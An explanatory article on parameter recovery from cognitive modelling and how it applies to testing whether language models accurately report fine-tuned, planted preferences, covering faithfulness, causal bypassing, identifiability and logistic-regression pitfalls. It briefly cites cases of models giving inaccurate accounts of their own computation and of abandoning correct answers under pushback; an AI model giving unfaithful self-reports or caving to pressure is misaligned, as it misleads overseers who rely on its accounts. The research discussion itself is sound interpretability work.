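# Parameter recovery as a test of what AI models say about themselves

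## What is parameter recovery, and why apply it to what a model says about itself?

Parameter recovery is a check that cognitive modellers run on their statistical methods. They simulate a decision-maker whose settings they chose, then test whether the method can infer those settings from the decisions alone. Since 2025, a few groups have tried something similar on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They train a randomly drawn preference into a model and then ask the model what it prefers.

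Both checks address the same difficulty, which is that nobody can look up the right answer. A psychologist who watches someone play slot machines for an hour can fit a mathematical model to the choices and estimate a learning rate of, say, 0.3, but can't look up the real figure in the player's head. A researcher who asks a language model why it picked one flat over another gets a fluent, specific reply, but can't look up the real reason either. Such replies can be wrong. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when the company asked its model Claude how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. When the company traced the computation, it found parallel paths, one working out the approximate size of the answer and another its last digit.

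### Fitting a model to choices

A computational model of behaviour is a set of equations that turns what a person has seen and done so far into a prediction of what they will do next. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a tutorial for psychologists and neuroscientists, use the example of a player choosing between two slot machines with unknown payout rates. One simple model keeps a running value for each machine and updates it after every play:

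new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. If a machine's value stands at 0.5 and the machine pays out 1, a player with α = 0.2 moves the value to 0.6, while a player with α = 0.8 moves it to 0.9. Another equation turns the values V₁ and V₂ into a choice:

probability of choosing machine 1 = exp(βV₁) / (exp(βV₁) + exp(βV₂))

When β is 0, the player chooses at random, and when β is large, the player almost always chooses the machine with the higher value. The model's parameters are the numbers, like α and β, that the equations don't specify and that can differ from person to person.

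Maximum likelihood is a common way to settle on values for them. Under any candidate pair of α and β, the model gives a probability to each choice the player really made, and the product of those probabilities is the likelihood of that pair. Suppose the player has made three choices. One candidate pair gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and another gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The products are 0.336 and 0.225, so the first pair accounts for the choices better. A computer searches for the pair that does best of all. (In practice it adds logarithms, which leads to the same pair and avoids rounding very small numbers to zero.)

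The search produces an answer for almost any data. Wilson and Collins warn that if a parameter has no influence on the likelihood, the optimiser will usually return a random value for it. The output may give no sign that this value is meaningless. The psychologist lacks ground truth, which is the correct answer obtained independently of the method under test.

Parameter recovery uses simulated data for which the true parameter values are known. Researchers choose parameter values, simulate choices from the model with them, and fit the model to those choices as though they came from a real participant. They then compare the fitted values with the original ones.

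Wilson and Collins describe even a successful recovery as a best-case scenario. The simulated player follows the equations exactly, whereas the processes in a real mind are probably far more complicated than any model of them. Passing the test is therefore evidence only that a method works when its assumptions are true, but if a method fails even here, there is little reason to trust it on real data.

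### Two ways to question a language model

A language model is a neural network that reads text and computes probabilities for what comes next. Its behaviour depends on numbers, often billions of them, which engineers also call parameters or weights. A single one of these numbers does not usually represent anything as clearly defined as a learning rate. From here on, "network weights" means these numbers, and "attribute weights" means how much a decision-maker cares about each feature of an option.

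A network's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but its activations change with every input. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the network computes as it turns input words into output words.

Fine-tuning means training an existing network further on new examples, each consisting of a prompt and a desired response. The training adjusts the network weights to raise the log-probability of the desired responses. This is maximum likelihood again, but with billions of adjustable numbers instead of the slot-machine model's two. Adjusting all of them takes a lot of computing resources, so Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a method that needs less, the low-rank adapter. It freezes each original matrix of network weights W and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. Training changes only B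 and A. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size Hu and colleagues discuss for the language model GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers. An adapter of rank 2, in which B has two columns and A has two rows, trains only 49,152, and they found that a rank of one or two can be enough.

Adapters also make it easier to study self-knowledge. Everything the training changed is in B and A, so a researcher can remove the change from some layers, keep it in others, and see which behaviour disappears. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) uses this method.

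Besides watching what a model does, there are broadly two kinds of method for finding out what drives its behaviour, and claims from either need checking.

One way to learn about a model's motives is to ask it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, point out that this is how people usually learn about one another's motives. But a sensible answer may have little to do with the particular model giving it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had models predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pushback, across nine behavioural evaluations. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their measured behaviour at only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement in pattern and 0 is none. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" produced predictions that did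 about as well, at 0.28, so what accuracy the models had seems to reflect general knowledge of AI assistants. *The Quine Test* (2026) gave one model's description of its own preferences to another model to see whether the second would then choose as the first did. Across ten models, descriptions of preferences that nobody had deliberately installed did not reliably improve the match on average.

The other kind of method is to read the model's internals. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use the name mechanistic interpretability for the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. A reading of the internals is also the output of an instrument and can be wrong, even when it appears to settle the matter, as it did with Claude's addition. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates activations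 into English. The developers do not know what an activation encodes, so they cannot check its translation directly. Instead, they train a further network to rebuild the activation from the English text, and count the translation as good if the rebuilt version is close to the original. Some translations are still wrong. One attributed to the input a phrase about a white jacket that was not there. Anyone can catch that mistake by rereading the input, but a mistaken claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch, and Anthropic recommends corroborating such claims by independent methods.

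Asking and reading are therefore untested against known answers, like the psychologist's fitting routine before a recovery study. They can be tested in a similar way, using a case where the right answer is known because somebody put it there.

### Target, learned and reported weights

Plunkett and colleagues trained the answer into OpenAI's models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by fine-tuning them to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Each character faces one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chooses between flats, each described by figures for the same five attributes. For each attribute, the experimenters draw a random number between −100 and +100, called the target weight.

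Suppose, with invented numbers, that Macbeth draws weights of −60 for floor area, +100 for ceiling height, +20 for natural light, −35 for quiet and +50 for walkability. He wants a small, noisy flat with very high ceilings. A flat's score is the sum of its attributes, each scaled from 0 to 1 and multiplied by its weight. A flat at 0.8, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 on the five attributes scores −19, and one at 0.4, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 scores 69, so Macbeth chooses the second. The training data contain 50 such choices for each character and never mention the weights. The result is a planted preference, which the experimenter chose and the model could learn only from examples.

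Fine-tuning may not give the model exactly the target weights, so the experimenters next estimate the weights it uses. They give it new pairs of flats and fit a logistic regression to its choices. The regression treats the probability of choosing flat A over flat B as 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s is the weighted sum of the five attribute differences between the flats. The fitted weights are called the learned weights.

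Finally, the experimenters ask the model how heavily it believes it weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to +100. They ask in a fresh conversation, where the prompt shows two flats but none of the model's earlier choices. Plunkett and colleagues averaged the answers to ten such prompts per character to get the reported weights.

The three sets for Macbeth might look like this. All the figures are invented, and the learned weights are rescaled so that the largest is 100.

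| Attribute | Target | Learned | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −60 | −40 | −45 |
| Ceiling height | +100 | +100 | +80 |
| Natural light | +20 | +35 | +60 |
| Quiet | −35 | −20 | +15 |
| Walkability | +50 | +45 | +40 |

The training fell somewhat short on floor area, perhaps because the model still partly assumes that people like space, but the report is close to what the model does. The report has the wrong sign for quiet. It gives quiet as a point in a flat's favour, although the model's choices count it against the flat. Only comparing the reported weights with the learned weights separates these cases properly, and Atkinson and colleagues call agreement between the two faithfulness. Comparing the learned weights with the target weights shows how well the planting worked.

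### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

The experiment starts much like parameter recovery. In both cases the experimenter sets the true values, uses them to generate choices, withholds the values, and tests whether an instrument can recover them. Drawing the values at random matters more for a language model than for a simulated gambler, because language models have been trained on a lot of text about what people want from a flat and could often guess an ordinary preference correctly. Common sense would not help them guess a randomly drawn preference, such as Macbeth's dislike of floor space.

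Researchers cannot give people randomly chosen preferences, so studies of people have no target weights. They can still compare the weights fitted to people's choices with the weights people report, which corresponds to comparing a model's learned and reported weights. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* and found average correlations between 0.57 and 0.86 across their studies. The experiment on language models is better controlled in this respect because it has target weights, and Plunkett and colleagues found a substantial match between learned and reported weights.

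The ground truth is less certain than in a simulation, though. A simulated gambler's learning rate is exactly the number the programmer typed in. A language model's target weights are only what the experimenter aimed for. Its reports have to be judged against the weights it actually learned, which are estimated with a logistic regression. If those estimates are wrong, an accurate report will look inaccurate. The regression in a planted-preference experiment should therefore pass an ordinary parameter-recovery test before anyone uses it to grade the model's answers.

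The main flaw in the analogy is that self-report has no separate measuring instrument. A psychologist's fitting routine is separate from the simulated gambler and receives only the gambler's choices. Changing the gambler's learning rate can change the routine's answer only by changing those choices, so a match between true and fitted values is good evidence that the routine extracts the learning rate from behaviour. In self-report, the same network makes the choices and describes them, and the fine-tuning that planted the preference has changed that network, possibly including the parts that produce descriptions.

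In the Macbeth example, training might build a single mechanism for scoring flats, which the model also uses when asked about its weights. It might equally build that mechanism and a separate association between Macbeth and high ceilings, used only when someone asks for a description. The reported weights could match the learned weights in either case. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call the second possibility causal bypassing, meaning that the intervention makes the report accurate by a route that does not run through the state reported. They quote an earlier paper by Betley and colleagues, which left open whether reports and behaviour might simply be "two different effects of the same training data". Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may have instilled accurate reporting as a side effect in their own experiment.

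The source of a correct description would not matter to a user who only wants to know what the model will do with the next pair of flats. It matters to Morris and Plunkett because they want reports that stay accurate in situations unlike the training data, and a stored fact about oneself would not necessarily change when the behaviour does. They look for what they and Atkinson and colleagues call grounding. A report is grounded if the process it describes causes it.

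There is experimental evidence for this concern. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to report their own low-level internal signals, such as the activation of a particular neuron. After standard fine-tuning, the models scored well on accuracy but failed when the experimenters intervened to test whether the reports depended on the signals. A fitting routine has no comparable way to be right, because it receives only the choices.

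## How is a recovery study run, and what counts as passing?

Sometimes the choices contain too little information for a fitting routine to estimate the parameters accurately. The amount of information depends on the model, the experiment and the parameter values, so modellers run a new recovery study for each combination they plan to use. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* describes a widely cited procedure.

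### From chosen values to recovered ones

A routine may recover a parameter well over one part of its range and badly over another, so the choice of values to simulate can decide the result. Wilson and Collins advise researchers who have real data to simulate the range of values that their fits produced. Researchers reusing a published model can take the range from earlier studies. For a new model, Wilson and Collins recommend simulating as wide a range as possible to find out where recovery breaks down. If researchers keep only the values that are recovered well, the test won't show whether the routine works for real participants whose values lie elsewhere. Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) had data from 548 people on five tasks, so in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* they used the fitted values as the true values in their simulations.

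The simulated experiment should match the planned one in its number of trials, its options and its payouts, because the result applies only to that design. Lüken, Heathcote and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter identifiability in evidence-accumulation models*, show how much the design can affect recovery. They simulated quick decisions between two answers, such as whether a string of letters is a word, using models in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. When the simulated participants made few mistakes, the fitting routine recovered the parameters poorly. The researchers recommend tasks on which people make mistakes 15% to 35% of the time if there are few trials, and 5% to 35% if there are many.

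The next step is to fit the model by searching for the best parameter values. The search can get stuck at a local maximum, a point that is better than all its neighbours but not the best overall. Wilson and Collins restart the search from several random points and keep the best result. It makes sense to rule out a stuck search before blaming the experiment, since a stuck search and uninformative data both produce wrong estimates.

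Researchers finish by plotting each recovered value against the true one. If recovery is perfect, every point falls on the diagonal. They should also plot the recovered parameters against each other. If they drew the true values of α and β independently but the recovered values are correlated, the parameters are trading off in the fit, so that an error in one goes with a compensating error in the other. Wilson and Collins recommend reporting any such trade-off, because otherwise a psychologist who finds the same correlation in real data could mistake it for a fact about people. When recovery is poor, they suspect either too little data or a bug in the code, and say that a bug is fairly likely in their experience.

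### One thousand simulated gamblers

Wilson and Collins demonstrate the procedure on the slot-machine player. Machine 1 pays out with probability 0.2 and machine 2 with probability 0.8, and the player makes 1,000 choices. The player's values for both machines start at 0, and a payout counts as 1. The player updates the values with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the learning-rate equation introduced earlier, and turns them into choices with the softmax rule, the β equation.

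Take a player with α = 0.2 and β = 5. On the first trial both values are 0, so the player has a 0.5 probability of choosing each machine. Suppose the computer's random draw picks machine 2, and it pays out. V₂ rises to 0.2, and the probability of choosing machine 2 again becomes e¹ / (e⁰ + e¹), or 0.73. If the player does choose it again and it pays nothing, V₂ drops to 0.16 and the probability to 0.69. After 1,000 trials, the fitting routine must estimate α and β from the list of choices and payouts.

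Wilson and Collins ran the whole exercise 1,000 times with new parameter values each time. They drew α uniformly between 0 and 1, and β from an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, which makes small values common but also produces some very large ones. Fitted and true values agreed fairly well overall. Agreement for β was best when its true value was between 1 and 10. Recovery of both parameters was worse when β fell outside that range.

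The softmax rule shows why recovery is difficult when β is very low or very high. Suppose a player has learned values of 0.2 and 0.8 for the two machines. With β = 0.5, the player picks the better machine only 57% of the time, and choices that are nearly random carry little information about how the values changed. With β = 20, the player would pick the worse machine about six times in a million. With β = 40 that would be even rarer, so the two players' choices would look the same over 1,000 trials.

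In the distribution that Wilson and Collins used, about 37% of players have a β above 10 and about 10% have a β below 1, so nearly half fall outside the range where recovery is best. But poor recovery at a β of 40 does no harm if the real participants' fitted values all lie between 2 and 8.

### Correlation, bias, error and coverage

Many studies summarise recovery as a correlation between true and recovered values. *How the self-concept structures social role learning*, for example, reports correlations of 0.948 for a learning rate and 0.996 for a second parameter, from 200 simulated data sets. Even correlations this high don't by themselves show that the estimates are right.

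A routine that always returns half the true value plus 0.3 has a correlation of exactly 1 with the truth, but it is right only when the true value is 0.6. It turns 0.1 into 0.35 and 0.9 into 0.75. The correlation is perfect because its estimates plotted against the true values form a rising straight line, and correlation doesn't depend on how steep or high that line is. Anyone using this routine to compare a person at 0.2 with a person at 0.8 would get the order right but halve the difference.

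Bias is the average estimate minus the true value. It shows whether a routine's estimates are consistently too high or too low, but averaging it over a range of true values can hide errors in opposite directions. If the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the imaginary routine has an average bias of only 0.05, because its overestimates at the low end nearly cancel its underestimates at the high end.

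The root mean squared error prevents this cancelling by squaring each error before averaging:

RMSE = √(average of (true value − estimate)²)

For the imaginary routine it comes to 0.15, which is large for a parameter that runs from 0 to 1. But the figure depends on the parameter's scale. Lüken and colleagues point out that researchers therefore can't use it to compare one parameter with another, though they can use correlations.

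Some fitting methods also return an interval around each estimate. This allows a further check called coverage, which is the share of simulated data sets in which the interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should contain it about 95% of the time. *Modeling truncated and censored data with the diffusion model in Stan* reports both coverage and correlation for a model of response times in which some of the times are missing or cut off. Its 95% intervals contained the true value in 93% to 95% of data sets and its 50% intervals in 47% to 52%, and the correlations were 0.93 or higher. The coverage results make the evidence stronger than the correlations alone would, because they show that the stated uncertainty is also about right.

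The table compares the distorting routine with a noisy one, also imaginary, that returns the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.15. The true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The distorting routine reports intervals of ±0.05, and the noisy one ±0.29.

| Measure | Half the truth plus 0.3 | Truth plus random error |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Average bias | 0.05 | 0 |
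| Root mean squared error | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 20% | 95% |

Going by correlation alone, a researcher would pick the distorting routine, although its typical error is no smaller and its intervals are wrong four times out of five. (Its distortion is so regular that the researcher could undo it with simple arithmetic, but would first have to notice it, and a plot would show it at once.)

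Real distortions are usually less regular than this. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) describes a learning model in which recovery of the learning rate failed above a true value of 0.5. Above that value, the average estimate stayed roughly constant as the true rate rose, and it depended mainly on a separate noise parameter, which set how random the simulated choices were. Two groups of people who learned equally fast but differed in how noisy their choices were could therefore appear to differ in learning rate. The noise parameter was recovered with negligible bias.

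Another weakness of correlation is that it depends on how widely the researcher spread the true values. The noisy routine in the table has a correlation of 0.89 when the true values range from 0 to 1, but the same errors give a correlation of 0.36 when the true values range only from 0.4 to 0.6. When all the true values are equal, correlation is undefined. *Estimation of Rational Inattention--Additive Random Utility Models* (2026), which tests a method for fitting a model of economic choice, sets every parameter to 0.5 and so relies on bias and error. Raising the sample size from 50 to 200 cut the root mean squared error by between 53% and 61%, depending on the parameter, slightly more than the 50% usually expected from four times the data. At a sample size of 200, the biases were at most 0.016, which is small compared with the scatter of the estimates.

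### Pass marks

Researchers have not agreed on what correlation counts as a pass. Guo, Roelofs and Figner (2025), in *Improving Parameter Recovery in Computational Models*, cite a suggested minimum of 0.7, find that most parameters of their own reinforcement-learning model fall below it even with clean data, and relax the standard to 0.5. Pike and colleagues recovered a reward-sensitivity parameter with a correlation of about 0.46 and rated this "fair". *Statistical learning shapes pain perception and prediction independently of external cues* rates any correlation below 0.5 as "poor".

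Whether recovery is good enough depends on the conclusion the researcher wants to draw. A constant bias doesn't affect how people rank, but it would make a claim that a patient's learning rate is 0.3 wrong. For studies that compare groups, Wilson and Collins suggest simulating the comparison. The researcher simulates two groups of players whose parameters differ by a known amount, fits the model to all of them and runs the planned statistical test. Repeating this many times shows how often the test detects the difference, which is the study's statistical power.

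### Recovering the model itself

All of this assumes that the researcher is fitting the right model. Usually there are several candidates, and researchers choose between them by how well they fit. A model with more parameters almost always fits better, even when the extra parameters capture only noise, so the comparison needs a penalty. Wilson and Collins use the Bayesian information criterion, in which L is the likelihood at the best-fitting values, k is the number of parameters and T is the number of trials:

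BIC = −2 log L + k log T

The model with the lowest score is selected. With 1,000 trials, log T is about 6.9, so two extra parameters add about 13.8 to a model's score, and the log-likelihood has to rise by about 6.9 to offset this.

Model recovery tests whether model comparison selects the model that generated the data. The researcher simulates data from every candidate model, fits every candidate to every data set, and records which model the comparison selects. The results go into a confusion matrix, with a row for each generating model and a column for each selected model. Each cell gives the proportion of the row's data sets for which the comparison selected the column's model. If the comparison always selects the right model, the diagonal is all ones and every other cell is zero.

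Wilson and Collins did this for five accounts of the slot-machine player:

- Model 1 presses buttons at random, perhaps favouring one side.
- Model 2 usually repeats a choice that paid out and switches after one that didn't.
- Model 3 is the Rescorla–Wagner learner with softmax choice.
- Model 4 tends to repeat its recent choices whether or not they paid.
- Model 5 combines Models 3 and 4, and has four parameters.

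Each model generated 100 simulated datasets. Model comparison selected Model 1 for all of the datasets it had generated, but selected Model 5 for only 30% of its own. β was drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which made most simulated players' choices very noisy and Models 3 to 5 hard to tell apart. Adding 1 to every β made the models much easier to distinguish.

A researcher with real data needs the reverse probability, which is the chance that the winning model generated the data. Wilson and Collins calculate this with Bayes' rule, treating the five models as equally likely beforehand, and the ranking reverses. A win for Model 1 is only 54% likely to be correct, because Model 1 also wins on many noisy data sets that other models produced. (The 54% implies that Model 1 won on about a fifth of the other four models' data sets, on average.) A win for Model 5 is 97% likely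 to be correct, because it almost never wins on data from another model.

Published results vary a good deal. In *How the self-concept structures social role learning*, the comparison always identified the model that had generated the data. Results were mixed in *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025), a study of planning over two successive choices. The comparison identified one model perfectly, but when the fullest version of another model had generated the data, it often selected a simpler version, probably because the full version contains all the simpler versions' update rules.

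Even a perfect matrix covers only the listed candidates. If none of them resembles what people do, the comparison will still select one as the best.

### Mood models that failed

Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, tested models that researchers already used. These models treat mood as a running total of good and bad outcomes in which older outcomes count for less. A forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast outcomes fade, so an outcome from three trials ago counts for γ³ times its original weight. Some versions multiply good outcomes by a number a, so that they can count for more or less than bad ones. Others add δ times the current mood to the next outcome, so that mood affects how that outcome counts.

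Carrillo and colleagues combined these options into eight models, added two simple controls, and simulated 200 participants for each, with two sequences of 75 outcomes. They first simulated mood ratings without noise. The comparison correctly identified every model that treated good and bad outcomes alike. When a model with an asymmetry had generated the data, the comparison consistently chose the simpler version without it.

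A researcher applying these models to real people could therefore have concluded that good and bad outcomes weigh equally when they don't. The researchers, some of whom had introduced the asymmetry in an earlier study, call the result disconcerting because many learning models contain a similar term. Further analysis traced the failure to an interaction of several factors, not simply to having too many parameters.

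Recovery also varied by parameter. The correlations between true and recovered values were above 0.86 for γ and for the weights on baseline mood, outcomes and time, but between 0.32 and 0.65 for a and δ. When Carrillo and colleagues added as much noise as they estimated in real ratings, the correlations for a and δ fell below 0.40.

They dropped the asymmetric models before analysing ratings from real volunteers. A model that includes δ won the comparison among the remaining candidates. Its recovery as a model had been almost perfect, but that was measured by the probability that one model is more common than its rivals across all participants. This probability can approach 1 while the size of δ in any one person remains uncertain. When the volunteers repeated the tasks two weeks later, their δ estimates from the two sessions were not significantly correlated on any task.

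The same simulations exposed a problem with how many studies fill in missing mood ratings. These studies ask for a rating only every few trials and draw straight lines between ratings to fill the gaps. When Carrillo and colleagues did this to simulated data, the model comparison correctly identified only one model, the control in which mood drifts in a straight line over time. It tended to favour more complex models with an asymmetry, even when much simpler ones had produced the data.

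### Why a pass is a best case

The simulated gambler updates its value estimates by the Rescorla–Wagner rule on all 1,000 trials, without the lapses that boredom can cause in people, so Wilson and Collins treat a successful recovery as a best case.

Researchers can test how much fitting the wrong model affects the estimates by simulating one process and fitting another. Wilson and Collins simulate players who lean towards the left-hand machine regardless of its value. A model with no term for this habit treats it as noise, which distorts the estimate of β. Adding the term improves the estimate, even if researchers have no interest in the habit itself.

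Guo and colleagues made a smaller change, replacing 5% of the simulated choices with random ones, as if participants had briefly stopped paying attention. When they fitted the original model by maximum likelihood, recovery got worse for every parameter of their reinforcement-learning model, and most of all for β. They then simulated two groups with a medium-sized difference in learning rate. A strict statistical test detected the difference in 93% of runs with clean data, but in only 9% with 5% random choices. A recovery study on clean data would not have revealed this problem. Fitting methods that penalise surprising choices less heavily raised the detection rate from 9% to between 29% and 71%, depending on the method.

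A recovered parameter may also not mean what its name suggests. In Pike and colleagues' study, simulations recovered most parameters well, and real participants' values were fairly stable over two weeks. If a learning rate measured a general trait, people with a high rate on one task should tend to have a high rate on another. But the study generally found no such relationship between similar parameters from different tasks, except among those resembling β. No simulation could have revealed this, because a simulated player's learning rate is by definition the α in the equation. Wilson and Collins know of no easy solution to the gap between simulated and real behaviour, and advise researchers to be humble when presenting their results.

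## When do different parameter values produce the same choices?

A recovery study can fail even when the code has no bugs, because two settings of a model's parameters may predict exactly the same behaviour. No fitting routine can then tell which setting produced the data, however many trials the researcher collects. A parameter is identifiable when no two of its values predict the same data.

Spektor and Kellen (2018), in *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models*, illustrate the problem with Schweickert's model of short-term memory. People study some words and then try to recall them. With probability I, the memory of a word is intact. If it isn't, the person may still piece the word together from what remains, with probability R. The probability of correct recall is therefore:

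I + (1 − I)R

Suppose someone recalls 90% of the words. They might have intact memories of 90% of the words and never reconstruct a lost one (I = 0.9, R = 0). They might also have no intact memories and reconstruct 90% of the words (I = 0, R = 0.9). I = 0.5 and R = 0.8 fits too, as does every other pair for which R = (0.9 − I) / (1 − I). Testing the person on a million more words would measure the recall rate more precisely, but it wouldn't show which pair is correct.

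A different experiment might settle it, if a psychologist found words that people store equally well but can never reconstruct. R would be 0 for those words, so their recall rate would equal I. Spektor and Kellen note that researchers using this model have relied on complex designs to constrain it.

Identifiability can be global or local. A model is globally identifiable if no two settings of its parameters make the same predictions for the planned experiment. It is locally identifiable if one setting fits the collected data better than all others. (Elsewhere in statistics, "local" often refers to a small neighbourhood of parameter values instead.) A globally identifiable model may still not be locally identifiable. Spektor and Kellen imagine a model that predicts either the responses a-a-a-a or the responses b-b-b-b, depending on its parameter. If a participant responds a-b-a-b, each prediction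 is right half the time, so the data don't favour either value.

Something similar happens with real participants. Spektor and Kellen describe Humphries and colleagues' study of the Iowa gambling task, in which people draw cards from decks with unknown payoffs. One participant's best-fitting parameters described someone with a good memory who chose impulsively but consistently. Another set fitted the same choices equally well but described someone with a poor memory who chose inconsistently and paid more attention to losses than to wins.

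### Only relative weights

The model of weighted choice used in planted-preference experiments has identifiability problems of its own. They are easiest to see with two attributes:

P(A) = logistic(b(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂))

This is the logistic regression formula described earlier with one new parameter, b, a positive number that sets how consistently the chooser follows the weights. Here d₁ and d₂ are the differences between options A and B, and w₁ and w₂ are the attribute weights. The parameter b has the same effect as β in the slot-machine model, because with two options the softmax rule is the logistic function of β times the difference in value.

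Different parameter values can produce the same choices because b multiplies both weights. Weights of 80 and 40 with b = 0.05 give products of 4 and 2, as do weights of 40 and 20 with b = 0.1, and weights of 8 and 4 with b = 0.5. For a pair of flats with differences of 0.5 and −0.5, all three choosers pick A with probability 0.73, and their probabilities match for every other pair too. A researcher can learn from the choices that the first attribute counts twice as much as the second and that more of either is better, but not whether the chooser has strong preferences and follows them loosely or has weak preferences and follows them closely.

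The same ambiguity arises when researchers train a preference into a model. In the training examples that Plunkett and colleagues used, each character always takes the higher-scoring option, so a Macbeth with weights of 80 and 40 would produce the same examples as one with weights of 8 and 4. The language model therefore can't learn the absolute size of the target weights from these examples.

Atkinson and colleagues deal with this by fixing the scale. They rescale each character's target weights so that the largest has an absolute value of 100, and do the same to the fitted weights. Products of 4 and 2, for example, become 100 and 50, which a researcher can compare with the target.

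Rescaling the products so that the largest becomes 100 hides how consistent the chooser is. Products of 4 and 2 become 100 and 50, but so do products of 0.4 and 0.2, which describe a much less consistent chooser. If A is better by 1 on the first attribute and equal on the second, the chooser with products of 4 and 2 picks A 98% of the time, and the chooser with 0.4 and 0.2 only 60%. Rescaling also spreads errors from one weight to another. If the regression estimates the first product as 5 instead of 4, the second weight falls from 50 to 40, even though the estimate of the second product was right.

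### Attributes that vary together

Suppose that whenever one flat in a pair has more floor area, it also has higher ceilings, and by the same amount on the 0-to-1 scale. Then d₁ and d₂ are always equal, and the weighted sum becomes (w₁ + w₂)d₁, so only the sum of the two weights affects the choices. Weights of 80 and 40 produce the same choices as 0 and 120, or as 200 and −80, so the researcher can't tell whether the chooser likes high ceilings.

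These weights predict different choices when the two attributes don't differ by equal amounts in the same direction. If flat A is one unit larger than flat B but has ceilings one unit lower, a chooser with weights of 80 on size and 40 on ceiling height prefers A, while a chooser with weights of 0 and 120 prefers B. If the two attributes always differed by equal amounts in opposite directions, only w₁ − w₂ would be identifiable.

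Different weights can produce the same choices even when no two attributes change in proportion to each other. If a description lists bedroom area, the area of all other rooms, and total area, then total area is the sum of the other two, and no regression can separate the three weights. In general, a regression can separate the weights only if no attribute's differences are a fixed weighted sum of the other attributes' differences across all the trials. Separating five weights therefore requires at least five trials.

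Atkinson and colleagues drew each attribute's value at random from its range, which keeps attributes from being perfectly correlated. But they estimated each character's five weights from only 16 decisions, and in samples that small, it is normal for unrelated attributes to have chance correlations of around 0.25 in either direction. These correlations make the weights harder to tell apart, though still identifiable.

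### A chooser who never errs

Even choices without mistakes may not be enough to determine a chooser's weights. For example, a chooser might have weights of 80 and 40 on two attributes and always pick the higher-scoring option. The differences between options A and B (A minus B, in arbitrary units) are (1, −1) in the first pair and (−1, 3) in the second. The weighted sums are 80 − 40 = 40 and −80 + 120 = 40, so the chooser picks A both times.

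Other weights produce the same two choices as long as both sums are positive:

w₁ − w₂ > 0

−w₁ + 3w₂ > 0

Together these mean that w₂/w₁ lies between 1/3 and 1. Weights of 80 and 30 fit perfectly, and so do 80 and 75.

A third pair narrows the range if the two options are close enough for the remaining candidates to predict different choices. With differences of (−2, 3), the chooser's weighted sum is −160 + 120 = −40, so the chooser picks B, and the ratio must be below 2/3. A pair in which A is better on both attributes doesn't narrow the range, because all the remaining candidates predict A.

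Ordinary logistic regression fails on such data. Suppose the weights are in the correct ratio of 2 to 1. With b = 0.01, each of the two choices has a probability of 0.60, and the likelihood is 0.36. With b = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.98 and the likelihood is 0.96. Raising b always brings the likelihood closer to 1 without reaching it, so no finite value of b maximizes it. Statisticians call this complete separation. The software eventually stops and returns very large weights, whose size depends on when it stopped.

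Plunkett and colleagues had reason to expect data like this, because they ran their models at a temperature of 0, where a language model always gives its most probable answer. A model that slightly prefers flat A then picks it as reliably as a model that strongly prefers it. Plunkett and colleagues kept the estimates finite by giving each weight a standard normal prior, which makes large weights unlikely before any data come in. Atkinson and colleagues penalized the squared weights instead. At the strength they chose, this has nearly the same effect, because both methods subtract half the sum of the squared weights from the log-likelihood.

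A penalty can change the ratio of the weights as well as their size. With the two pairs above, this penalty gives weights of about 0.23 and 0.36, which rescale to 64 and 100. The true values are 100 and 50, and the fitted model now gets the first choice wrong. This happens because the options in the second pair differ by 3 on the second attribute, so even a small weight on that attribute has a large effect. Two trials are an extreme case, and the penalty matters less with the 50 choices per character that Plunkett and colleagues collected. A recovery study could measure how much less.

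Atkinson and colleagues also fitted the regression to the probability that the network assigned to each answer, which is better data than the choices alone. As they point out, a probability of 98% carries more information about the model's preferences than one of 52%, though both count as a choice of A. Suppose the network gives A a probability of 98.2% in both of the pairs above, which is a log-odds of 4. If u₁ and u₂ are the products of b with each weight, then u₁ − u₂ = 4 and −u₁ + 3u₂ = 4. The only solution is u₁ = 8 and u₂ = 4, so the ratio of the second weight to the first is exactly 1/2. This answer is exact only if the network's log-odds are a weighted sum of the differences, and a penalty would still shift it a little. Psychologists don't have this option, because they can't read a person's choice probabilities.

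### Trade-offs in prospect theory

In many published models, the parameters are identifiable in principle, but changing one can cancel most of the effect of changing another. Prospect theory, a leading account of how people choose between gambles, gives a gain of x dollars the value x^g and a loss of x dollars the value −λx^h. The exponents g and h set how quickly extra dollars lose their impact. The multiplier λ is supposed to measure loss aversion, the tendency for losses to count for more than equal gains.

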